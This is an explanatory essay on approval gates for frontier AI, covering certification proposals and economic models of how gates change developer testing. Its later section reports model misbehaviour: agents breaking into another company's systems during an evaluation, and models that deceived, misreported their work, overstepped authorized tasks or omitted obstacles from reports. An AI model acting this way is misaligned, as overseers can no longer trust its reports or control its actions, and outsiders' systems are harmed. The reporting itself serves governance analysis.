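# Regulatory approval gates for frontier AI: how they change what developers test and report

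## What is an approval gate, and how strict can it be?

An approval gate is a point that a product's maker may not legally pass until a regulator approves. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, and new aircraft types need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed similar gates for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. No US federal statute creates such a gate for frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides only for voluntary government access to new models, for up to 30 days, and according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

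The models that count as "frontier" change over time. In 2024 the term meant GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have long since overtaken. But few companies build frontier models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce a system. An approval gate is appealing partly because a regulator would have only a handful of applications to read.

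Rules built around an approval gate are called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) defines this as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without explicit approval based on experiments showing that the product is safe. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US courts might treat such rules, uses nearly the same definition, and both definitions put the burden of proof on the developer. The study considers three possible points for an AI gate: before training, before the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), and before the developer offers access over the internet while keeping the weights private.

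### Reports, standards, liability and the power to stop

Much of what American states require of frontier developers is reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer under a reporting duty must publish or submit written information, but can release its model without waiting for a reply.

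A safety standard specifies a property that the product or the firm must have. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day. Under a standard, the developer judges whether it complies, and the government steps in afterwards, if at all. An approval gate normally includes a standard, since the regulator needs criteria for its decision, but it also makes the developer wait for that decision.

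Liability applies even later, after someone has been harmed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans and imposed a duty of reasonable care. It would also have let the attorney general seek damages when a breach of that duty led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Salvador doubts that liability is enough on its own. He argues that negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the models well, and that the worst harms would exceed what any company could pay. A firm that follows industry custom is also unlikely to lose in court, so it gains little by inventing better safety methods. He grants that reforming liability law might solve some of these problems, and he would keep liability to support certification.

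An approval gate is most easily confused with a power to stop a model. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would create such a power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Without a judge's order, the release would go ahead. The difference between a gate and this power seems larger than Salvador allows in arguing that a regulator able to force a recall controls market entry in practice. Evidence about a new model is usually poor, and in that case a gate delays the release while a power to stop lets it proceed. Washington has already stopped models without a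 gate. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export-control restrictions and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Real bills combine these instruments. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports in its summary of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The News International reports that the bill would also let the government halt deployment of dangerous models. A Senate draft, which Stan (2026) covered in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, combines a duty of care with a government power to block models.

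### What the developer knows, and what it wants

The case for a gate starts from what economists call information asymmetry, when one side knows much more than the other. An AI developer has the model's weights and training data, ran the tests, and knows which results it left out of its submission. Models surprise their developers too, but the regulator starts with far less knowledge, and Salvador observes that developers in a largely unregulated industry are not very forthcoming about safety.

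This would hardly matter if the developer and the public wanted the same thing, since the regulator could ask the developer and believe the answer. But their interests differ because the developer collects most of the reward from a release while the worst harms fall on everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that a release is worth $1 billion to the developer and nothing to anyone else, and carries a 1% chance of $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the public would rather the developer held back. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, say $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.2 billion, less than the $1 billion it gains by releasing.

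Competition widens the gap, because a rival may launch first during any extra week of testing. Salvador cites a 2024 newspaper report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date. He expects a gate to help with the information problem, since a developer that wants a certificate has a reason to share what it knows. The developer also has a reason to share favorable information first, and much of a gate's design is meant to deal with that.

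### Salvador's certification process

The most detailed plan for an AI gate copies the FAA's type certification, the procedure for approving a new aircraft design. Salvador imagines a regulator called the Federal AI Administration and places four gates along the path developers already follow from first design to release.

The first gate is the **compute report**, in which the developer states how much computation it plans to use in training. Projects above 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications) enter the approval process. Those below the threshold normally don't, though the regulator could include a smaller model with an unusual design. This report is the lightest of the four filings, but it determines which projects face the later gates. Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute is a poor filter because OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat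 many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. They would rather cover companies than models, using a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research. Salvador himself concedes part of the problem. He cites projections that a model with the capabilities the threshold implied in 2024 would cost over $150 million to train that year and $1 million by 2028, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models and cover a growing number of small developers.

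**Authorization to train.** Before training begins, the developer files an application with five parts:

- a full specification of the model, including its architecture, its training data and where the developer means to deploy it;
- a training timeline with the amount of computation for each phase;
- estimates of how capable the model will be at set checkpoints along the way, with a tolerance range around each;
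- the safety measures in force during training, with a margin for capabilities somewhat beyond those expected;
- the security of every data centre and other site that will hold the model.

Training may start only after a board of officials and independent machine-learning experts verifies the application. The original part of the proposal is the developer's forecast of the model's test scores, which the developer compares with the actual scores at each checkpoint during training. A forecast that is too high commits the developer to safeguards it didn't need, and one that is too low can bring closer scrutiny or a pause, so the developer has a reason to forecast honestly. In Salvador's extreme case, a model matches the state of the art a third of the way through its training run, and the board could then halt the run.

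**Certification basis and test plan.** While the model trains, the developer and the regulator write two documents. The regulator leads on the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet before deployment. The developer does most of the work on the certification plan, which sets out the experiments that will show the model meets each requirement. To pass this gate, the developer submits both documents and the final model.

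In aviation, the basis for approval can be very exact. One FAA rule requires a twin-engine airplane to have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2% from the point where it reaches 400 feet above the takeoff surface. Another requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For AI, Salvador gives a few example requirements, such as a low enough rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias, or reliable obedience to the files that tell automated visitors which pages of a website they may open. He doesn't attempt a full list, and he counts writing one among the deep challenges, which could make the scheme fail unless much more work is done on them. The aircraft analogy seems weakest here, because the FAA has had decades to learn what makes an aircraft safe enough, and nobody has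 a comparable list for a general-purpose model.

**The deployment card.** The developer then runs the planned experiments, gives the regulator the data, and uses it to argue that the model meets each requirement. If a requirement is abstract, the argument has to combine results from several experiments. The regulator checks the results and the reasoning. If a requirement isn't met, the developer can bring more evidence, change the model (and redo a large sample of the tests), or ask for a narrower deployment. If every requirement is met, the developer receives a model deployment card, which states the conditions under which it may deploy the model. Any deployment outside those conditions is illegal. The card comes with instructions for continued safety, which cover periodic tests, incident reports and inspections. The regulator can later fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

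### What makes a gate strict

Two gates that both apply at deployment can differ in almost every other way. Gate intensity, meaning how demanding a gate is, depends on several choices that lawmakers have to make.

One way approval gates differ in strictness is in the evidence they require from developers. In 1937 an American drug company cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company hadn't tested for toxicity because no one required it to. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required firms to submit evidence of safety, and the 1962 amendments added trials of whether a drug works.

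The proposals of 2026 differ considerably on who would produce the evidence. Anthropic's draft bill relies on independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA would get access to the model itself and to information on its training and safety tests.

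An approval gate can have one party produce the evidence and another check it. In aircraft certification, the manufacturer runs the flight tests, and the FAA has its own pilots fly the aircraft to verify the data.

Gates also differ in what happens if the regulator doesn't decide in time. Under the 1938 law the FDA had 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and the 1962 amendments gave it 180. The Gottheimer bill allows 30 days and a possible 30 more, and MeriTalk reports that a developer could deploy if the government failed to finish by then. Such a rule protects developers from slow reviews, but it also means that an understaffed agency approves by default. Slow reviews are a real worry, since the median FDA review of a new drug took 32.5 months in 1980, though this had fallen to 11 months by 2022.

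Gates differ in whether the regulator can refuse approval. The FDA could, and when its medical officer Frances Kelsey rejected the application for thalidomide, she kept a drug that turned out to cause birth defects off the American market. Under the Gottheimer bill, deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, which comes close to a refusal if the developer can't carry them out. The last choice is the penalty for a false statement. A fine or a lost certificate deters a developer only in proportion to its chance of being caught, so the penalty's effect depends heavily on how the regulator checks what developers report.

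Checking is therefore the best single measure of intensity, and it gives a scale of five steps.

| Step | What happens before release | What the regulator's answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | The developer tells the regulator what it will release, then releases it | There is no answer to wait for |
| 2. Records taken as true | The developer files test results and compliance statements, and the regulator reads them | The developer's word |
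| 3. Records spot-checked | The regulator compares some of the records with logs, sites or staff accounts | The developer's word, with some risk of discovery |
| 4. Tests repeated by the regulator | The regulator reruns some or all of the developer's tests on the model | Results it has seen for itself, on tests the developer knew |
| 5. Independent tests with power to refuse | The regulator, or a tester answerable to it, runs tests of its own and can say no | Evidence the developer did not select |

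Notification is the bottom of the scale and, strictly speaking, not a gate. A weak gate is at step 2 or barely above it. The regulator decides on unverified records, meaning results and statements that it accepts without checking. It may well have the legal power to refuse approval, but it has little basis for doing so unless the developer submits an incomplete file or admits to a failure in it.

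Salvador's process belongs at step 5 because his regulator would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, could add private ones, and could withhold the card. He also suggests that a weak gate might be enough for a light regime. The state reporting laws reach step 1 at most. The Gottheimer bill is harder to place because the NSA's review has a deadline. A review finished on time would sit at or near step 5, but if the deadline passes first, the developer has in effect only notified the government.

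## Why would a gate make a developer test more?

Safety tests cost money and can produce unfavorable results. A developer that can release a model whenever it likes will pay for tests only to the extent that they protect it from losses, such as lawsuits, lost customers or an expensive recall. An approval gate gives the developer a second reason to test, because it needs the results to get permission to sell the model. That permission can be worth far more than any loss the tests prevent.

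An invented example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, shows how large the difference can be. A developer has a finished model that is dangerous with probability 0.1. Releasing a dangerous model costs society 2,000, including 100 for the developer. Deployment is worth 500 to the developer. Basic tests cost 5 and find 30% of dangers, while full tests cost 20 and find 90%. When the tests find a danger, the developer fixes it for 30, and the fix works.

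If the developer runs no tests, its expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With basic tests it is 5 + 0.1 × (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 100) = 12.9, and with full tests it is 20 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100) = 23.7. Replacing 100 with 2,000 in each calculation gives society's expected cost.

| Tests run | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost | Developer's profit with no gate | Developer's profit if a gate demands full tests |
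|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 490 | 0 |
| Basic | 12.9 | 145.9 | 487.1 | −5 |
| Full | 23.7 | 42.7 | 476.3 | 476.3 |

Without a gate, even a careful, well-informed developer does best by testing nothing. Full tests catch a danger in 9 cases out of 100, and each catch saves the developer 70 (the 100 it would have lost, less the 30 for the fix), so the tests are worth 6.3 to the developer but cost 20. Each catch saves society 1,970, so the same tests are worth 177.3 to society. In general, a developer without a gate buys a test only if it costs less than p × d × (L − F), where p is the probability of danger, d is the share of dangers the test finds, L is the developer's own loss from a dangerous release and F is the cost of the fix. The formula omits deployment value because the developer collects it whether or not it tests.

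Now suppose a regulator refuses to approve any model that hasn't had the full tests, and can verify that the developer ran them. The developer gets 476.3 with the tests and zero without them, so it buys the tests. The gate costs the developer 13.7 and lowers society's expected cost by 157.3.

Greater liability could have a similar effect. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer would buy basic tests without a gate once its own loss from a dangerous release passed about 197, and full tests once that loss passed 280, which is only 14% of the social harm. This is an argument for liability, but it depends on courts making the developer pay, and *Certified Safe* gives reasons to doubt that they would.

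The developer runs only the tests the gate requires. If the regulator requires only basic tests, the developer won't run full tests, because they would cost it another 15 and save it only 4.2. Society's expected cost then stays at 145.9, so most of the gate's benefit depends on whoever writes the list of required tests.

A gate can give a developer reason to test even if an untested model might get through. If refusal is final, skipping the tests pays only when an untested model has more than a 97% chance of approval. But a refused developer can usually run the tests late and apply again. If that delay costs it 50, skipping the tests pays once the chance of approval exceeds about 78%. The milder the consequences of refusal, the more reliably the regulator has to spot an untested model. A developer that can win approval by reporting tests it never ran keeps the 500 and saves the 20, so the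 example depends heavily on the regulator's ability to verify that the tests were run.

### When it pays not to know

So far, finding a danger has cost the developer only the 30 for the fix. Suppose the law also requires the developer to announce any danger it finds, and the announcement costs it 150 in lost customers even after the fix. Finding a danger now costs 180, while releasing the model without knowing about the danger still costs 100, so the developer would turn down the tests even if they were free.

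*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models the general form of this problem. Many firms each sell a different product, and nobody knows at first how much harm each product causes. A firm can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by firm. Customers bear the harm. They know how harm varies across products in general but can't see whether a firm has tested, and they draw sensible conclusions when it discloses nothing. Firms disclose only true information. In the basic version, they aren't liable for harm.

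The following example of the effect again uses invented numbers, but its profit formula is the one Polinsky and Shavell derive for a straight-line demand curve. A product's harm is either 0 or 4, with equal probability. A firm's profit is (10 − h)² ÷ 4, where h is the harm its customers expect. Learning a product's harm costs 3 for half the firms and 10 for the other half.

First, suppose a law makes firms disclose whatever they know. A firm that tests earns 25 if the harm is 0 and 9 if it is 4, or 17 on average. Customers treat an untested product as average and expect a harm of 2, so a firm that doesn't test earns 16. Testing therefore raises average earnings by 1 but costs 3, so no firm tests, and the law fails to inform customers as intended.

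If disclosure is voluntary, the firms that can test cheaply do so. Those with good results publish them and earn 25, while those with bad results keep quiet, and customers can't tell them apart from firms that never tested. Two-thirds of the silent firms haven't tested and one-third are hiding bad results, so customers expect a harm of about 2.7 from a silent firm, and it earns about 13.4. A firm that tests earns 19.2 on average, so testing is worth 5.8. Half the firms test, whereas none did under the duty to disclose.

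Testing is more valuable to a firm when disclosure is voluntary, for two reasons. The firm can hide a bad result, and if it has no result to show, customers suspect it of hiding one. A duty to disclose removes both reasons. Customers can then trust that a silent firm has no result, so a firm no longer draws suspicion by not testing.

Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure can be better or worse overall than voluntary disclosure, and they report finding no simple condition for telling which. Its benefit is that customers see the bad results firms would otherwise hide. Their results also hold under liability for negligence, because a firm that took proper care in making its product pays nothing for harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated and stop caring about the risk, so the two disclosure rules lead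 to the same outcome.

A gate that refuses untested products makes it less profitable not to test. In the numerical example, a firm that doesn't test now earns 0 instead of 16, because it can no longer sell an untested product as if it were an average one. Learning is worth 17 even if the law makes the firm publish everything, so the firms that face a price of 10 test too. If the regulator also refuses every product with a harm of 4, learning is still worth 12.5, and all the firms still test. The same reasoning applies to the AI developer with the costly announcement. Full tests now cost it 37.2 in all, which it will pay for access to a market worth 500.

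A gate that only requires developers to submit whatever tests they have run is much closer to a duty to disclose. Developers still benefit from not knowing what other tests would show, and the gate may even increase that benefit. To remove it, the regulator has to treat a missing test as a reason to refuse approval, which means naming the test in advance.

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, a duty to disclose would not reduce testing. They doubt that any government knows enough to do so. When they wrote, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test whether a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke was toxic. A firm can legally remain ignorant of anything the required tests don't cover. The gap is probably wider for frontier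 AI, which still lacks a list of required tests.

The theory may also overestimate how strongly customers react to a firm's silence. It assumes they penalize a silent firm because they fear its product will harm them. But many of the worst harms from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought access to it, and customers have less reason to penalize a developer for silence about those harms.

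### How much evidence will a developer gather?

Developers test in rounds, and after each round they look at the results and decide whether to continue, apply for approval or give up. Assuming that they choose all their tests at once is therefore a simplification. Political scientists and economists have modelled this repeated decision with drug approval in mind, and their results suggest that a stricter gate does not always produce more testing.

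Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, study a firm that knows somewhat more about its product than the regulator does. Neither knows the product's true quality, a number between 0 and 1 that is also what the firm earns if the regulator approves. The firm has a private estimate, either high or low, and the regulator knows only how common each estimate is. The firm can run up to two experiments. Each costs money and ends in a success or a failure that everyone can see. Before each experiment, and after the last one, the firm may apply for approval (which also costs money) or withdraw.

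The regulator approves a product only if it expects the product's quality to exceed a bar, and Carpenter and Ting set the bar high enough that no product clears it without evidence. For example, the high estimate of quality might be 3 successes in 10 trials, the low estimate 2 in 10, and the bar 0.32. One successful experiment raises the high estimate to 4 in 11, or 0.36, which clears the bar. The same success raises the low estimate only to 3 in 11, or 0.27, so a firm with the low estimate needs a second success to reach 4 in 12, or 0.33.

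The regulator therefore rejects any application without at least one successful experiment, and in every equilibrium that Carpenter and Ting describe, both kinds of firm run at least one experiment. A firm free to sell without approval would have no reason to run any, because it earns something from every product it sells and would sell whatever the results. The mechanism is the same as in the AI example, except that here the firm also learns from its experiments whether applying is worthwhile.

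Firms with the most favorable private information about their product and an early success tend to apply first. The others keep experimenting to try to improve their record, or drop out. A long test record can therefore signal a marginal product. A firm with a low estimate of its product and an early success may be tempted to apply at once and pass for a firm with a better product. The regulator discourages this by rejecting some early applications, including good ones. It keeps out the worst products, but often can't separate those just above its bar from those just below. When it can't, the average quality of what it approves is no better than the bar.

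After a failed first experiment, a firm with a low estimate withdraws if another experiment and an application would cost more than it expects to gain. Much of this sorting may happen before a regulator sees anything. Of the 16,723 compounds for which Carpenter and Ting had reliable records of clinical development, firms had submitted 2,789 (16.7%) to the FDA. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because firms also abandon drugs for reasons unrelated to the regulator, and some of the compounds had been neither submitted nor abandoned. Carpenter and Ting used their data to study which approved drugs turned out to be mistakes, and didn't measure whether the gate had caused more testing.

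In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) ask how the amount of testing depends on who controls the process. In their model, a firm pays for the research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator (in some versions a doctor or patient) gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Everyone starts with the same belief about how likely the product is to be good. Research moves that belief up or down a little at a time, and its results are public and truthful. The firm stops when the belief is high enough for approval, or so low that more research isn't worth the cost.

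In this theory, the firm pays for evidence only to persuade others. A gate leads it to test more by making the regulator hard to persuade.

Suppose that approving a good product is worth 100 to the regulator and approving a bad one costs it 300. The regulator breaks even when it believes the product has a 75% chance of being good. If the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, the regulator has to approve at 75%, so the firm stops testing as soon as the belief reaches that level. When research is free and instant and the belief starts at 50%, the firm wins approval two-thirds of the time, and a quarter of the approved products are bad. Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement to the early twentieth-century US drug market, when a committee of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't order more research.

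A regulator that can send the firm back for more evidence will do so, because it gains from the research and the firm pays for it. The bar for approval rises above 75%. Approval now takes more research, so the firm gives up sooner when early results are poor. Approved products have more evidence behind them, but doubtful ones get less research than before. Henry and Ottaviani see this arrangement in the drug law of 1938.

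The regulator does better still if it can announce its approval standard before the research starts and then stick to it, as they suggest the FDA could after 1962. In general, the announced standard should be somewhat lower than the one the regulator would insist on if it decided during the research. Lowering the standard slightly does the regulator little harm and keeps the firm testing through a run of bad results. Both sides do better than they would if the regulator kept asking for more. This counts in favor of the certification basis in *Certified Safe*, which fixes the requirements before the developer runs its final experiments, and against a gate whose requirements grow during the review.

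Whether the strictest gate is best depends on how expensive research is and how much harm delay does. If research is free and delay does no harm, Henry and Ottaviani find that a standard announced in advance gives the ideal result, in which every good product passes and every bad one fails. Once research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, the take-it-or-leave-it arrangement does better. The regulator in the other arrangements ignores both the firm's costs and its profits, so it asks for too much evidence and the firm abandons too many good products.

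This is a weaker argument for leaving AI developers alone than it may seem. Even in the take-it-or-leave-it arrangement, someone who cares about the public's or the customer's interests sees every result and can refuse. The comparison also counts only the two players' gains and losses, so it includes harm to outsiders only if the regulator takes that harm into account.

A gate can also cause too much testing. If approval is very profitable, a firm may run trials that cost society more than the information is worth, and a regulator that cares about those costs should set a high bar to discourage such trials. The FDA can also limit testing by stopping human trials before they begin. Henry and Ottaviani report that, of 1,410 applications to start human trials in 2013, the FDA put 8.9% on hold and eventually authorized about half of the trials it had held.

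In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) draws on both theories to discuss AI. A regulator probably has a higher bar for release than the firm does, which gives firms a reason to experiment more. He thinks the value of this extra experimentation depends on the particular requirements and on how useful the results are to everyone else. He also adds a motive that the two theories leave out. Drug companies make more of their money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug. AI developers replace their models quickly, so they would have a similar reason to avoid a reputation for skipping tests.

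The theories in Carpenter and Ting and in Henry and Ottaviani both assume that experiments are public, which fits AI badly. Carpenter admits that this isn't quite true even of drugs, since a company can see parts of its late-stage trial records that the regulator can't. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers without anyone outside the company knowing, and can repeat it until it likes the result.

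### Where the mechanism fails

A gate adds an incentive to test that is roughly the value of the market multiplied by the difference testing makes to the chance of approval. When that difference is close to zero, the incentive is too, however valuable the market.

A gate gives a developer no extra reason to test if approval is certain. In Henry and Ottaviani's theory, a regulator that starts out confident enough approves at once, and the firm does no research. If everyone is approved, the AI developer has the same choice as without a gate, between a profit of 490 without tests and 476.3 with them. Approval by default at an understaffed agency has nearly the same effect.

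A gate also fails to prompt testing when approval is too unlikely. Henry and Ottaviani show that if the initial belief is low enough, the firm does no research regardless of the bar the regulator announces, because even the most lenient bar the regulator could accept is too far away. The same would happen with a promising model if the regulator demanded something impossible, such as proof that no user could ever turn the model to a criminal purpose, which no set of tests can provide. In the worked example, the developer stops buying full tests if they give it less than about a 4.5% chance of approval. It can still run cheaper tests for its own purposes, but the gate no longer gives it a reason to.

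Delay reduces the value of reaching the market. Suppose the AI model loses 20 of its 500 in value for every week of review, because rivals release newer models. After 24 weeks the developer has lost 480, which is more than the 476.3 it stood to earn. If it expects a review that long, it won't apply, and it won't pay for tests that serve only the application. Most frontier models would be out of date before the end of a review as slow as the FDA's in 1980. Keeping a safe and useful model off the market can also be a harm.

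The developer must also expect to keep its reward after it passes. Henry and Ottaviani consider what happens if the buyer sets the price only when the firm asks for approval. The buyer takes the whole gain, and because the firm expects this, nobody does any research. A regulator that added expensive conditions after the developer had paid for its tests would create a milder version of the same problem.

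A gate also gives a developer less reason to test if the developer can earn the reward without approval. *Certified Safe* places unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company, first among its five main challenges. A model that writes its developer's own software may be worth a great deal before any customer uses it. If internal use brought in 200 of the 500, refusal would still cost the developer 300, enough to make full tests worthwhile. If internal use brought in nearly all of the 500, the developer could skip both the gate and the tests.

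Tests before release cannot find dangers that appear only in use. Merck withdrew Vioxx, an approved arthritis drug, in September 2004 after a trial in patients with colon polyps showed a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyze cases like this, in which the regulator learns more once an activity is under way but undoing it is costly. They ask when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. The promise protects the developer's reward, and so its incentive to test before approval, but it also removes a reason to keep looking afterwards. In the AI example, full tests still leave a 1% chance that the developer releases a dangerous model, which accounts for 20 of society's expected cost of 42.7.

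## Does a gate make developers test for the risks the public bears?

A gate can make a developer test more without making it test for the dangers that matter most to the public. Salvador claims only that a gate shifts firms' incentives "partially" towards the national interest, and he leaves the difference between strict and weak gates to future research.

The shift is partial because the need for approval gives a developer a new reason to run only the tests required by the certification basis, the regulator's list of requirements. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, likewise expect firms under an approval regulator to follow the practices it specifies more closely. Developers will therefore test for help with weapons if the list covers it, but a list that covers only accurate and inoffensive answers will lead them to add tests of accuracy and tone instead.

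A gate at deployment also comes too late for some risks, such as the theft of a model's weights before the developer applies for approval. This is one reason Salvador wants the regulator to check security before training begins.

### Which risks would a developer test for anyway?

Without a gate, how much a developer tests depends on the share of the harm it bears itself. That share was a twentieth in the earlier worked example, but it varies widely between risks. When a model invents a legal citation or gives bad medical advice, the paying user suffers and may move to a rival, so the developer loses money too. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims never bought anything from the developer, and the customer who asked for the help has no reason to leave.

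Sorting the main dangers by who pays for them gives the predictions below. They come from the economic argument and not from any measurement.

| Danger | Who bears most of the harm | Would the developer test for it without a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, bad advice | Paying users | Yes, as long as the tests cost less than the lost sales |
| An agent that oversteps its instructions or misreports its work | Users, and outsiders whose systems it touches | Mostly, because business customers notice |
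| Theft of the weights | The developer and its country | Enough to stop a rival or a criminal, probably not a foreign state |
| Help with cyberattacks | Other companies and public services | Too little |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | The general public | Too little |
| Loss of control over a model | Potentially everyone | Too little, except where the problem shows up in ordinary use |

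Tests for the dangers in the lower rows are national-interest tests, meaning they look for harms that fall mainly on the public or the state. Theft of model weights belongs partly in that group. A developer whose weights are stolen loses an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it will spend heavily on security. But *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, a policy institute, suggesting that even large investments in security may not keep out the best-equipped states. The extra spending needed against a foreign intelligence service mostly protects the country, so a developer has little commercial reason to pay for it.

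### What OpenAI and Anthropic do without a gate

The two leading American developers test for public risks much more than the table predicts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model it released in September, has about three pages on health advice and invented facts. It has about fifty on whether the model behaves as intended and whether people can detect when it doesn't. Some of the results come from outside testers, including Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI didn't need any regulator's approval to release the model. Page counts are a poor guide to spending, and a company presumably runs many commercial tests that it never publishes, but a developer that cared only about its customers would hardly have produced those fifty pages.

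Anthropic has also worked on dangers that lose it few customers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method focused on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reported the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The company chose the goal and judged the result itself.

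Test results have also led developers to delay models. In August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI says it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation in July. It held back some larger training runs until 28 August.

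The most expensive decision came on 28 September, when OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform, without checking back.

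This is good evidence that a developer will act on bad results when no law compels it to, but weaker evidence that the developer was acting for the public. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous to outsiders, but also a bad product, particularly for the businesses that OpenAI hoped would give it long tasks with little supervision. The table lists this failure among those a developer would mostly test for anyway. Nobody has a comparable case in which a company shelved a model solely because of harm to strangers, even though its customers would have liked it.

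Seven weeks later, and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after holding back the previous version, and it may have had good reasons to release this one, but it alone decided what standard each version had to meet. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for its caution and argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such a decision.

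OpenAI has in effect built gates of its own. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation oversees these decisions. The company admits that the reviews slow its releases, but it can't convincingly promise to keep them through a year in which rivals release faster.

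Anthropic has already withdrawn one such promise, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The condition is understandable, because a pause by one company does little for the public if another releases an equally dangerous model the same month, but it means the promise no longer applies when competition is fiercest.

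Both companies have since paused some work out of caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delays costly and said no particular safety problem had prompted the six-week delay.

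In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he thinks competition can also improve safety. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This gives developers a private reason to test for public risks, at least while talented staff care about them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the effect exists but thinks Anthropic's standard is still far too low, and notes that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices for safety and sometimes doesn't.

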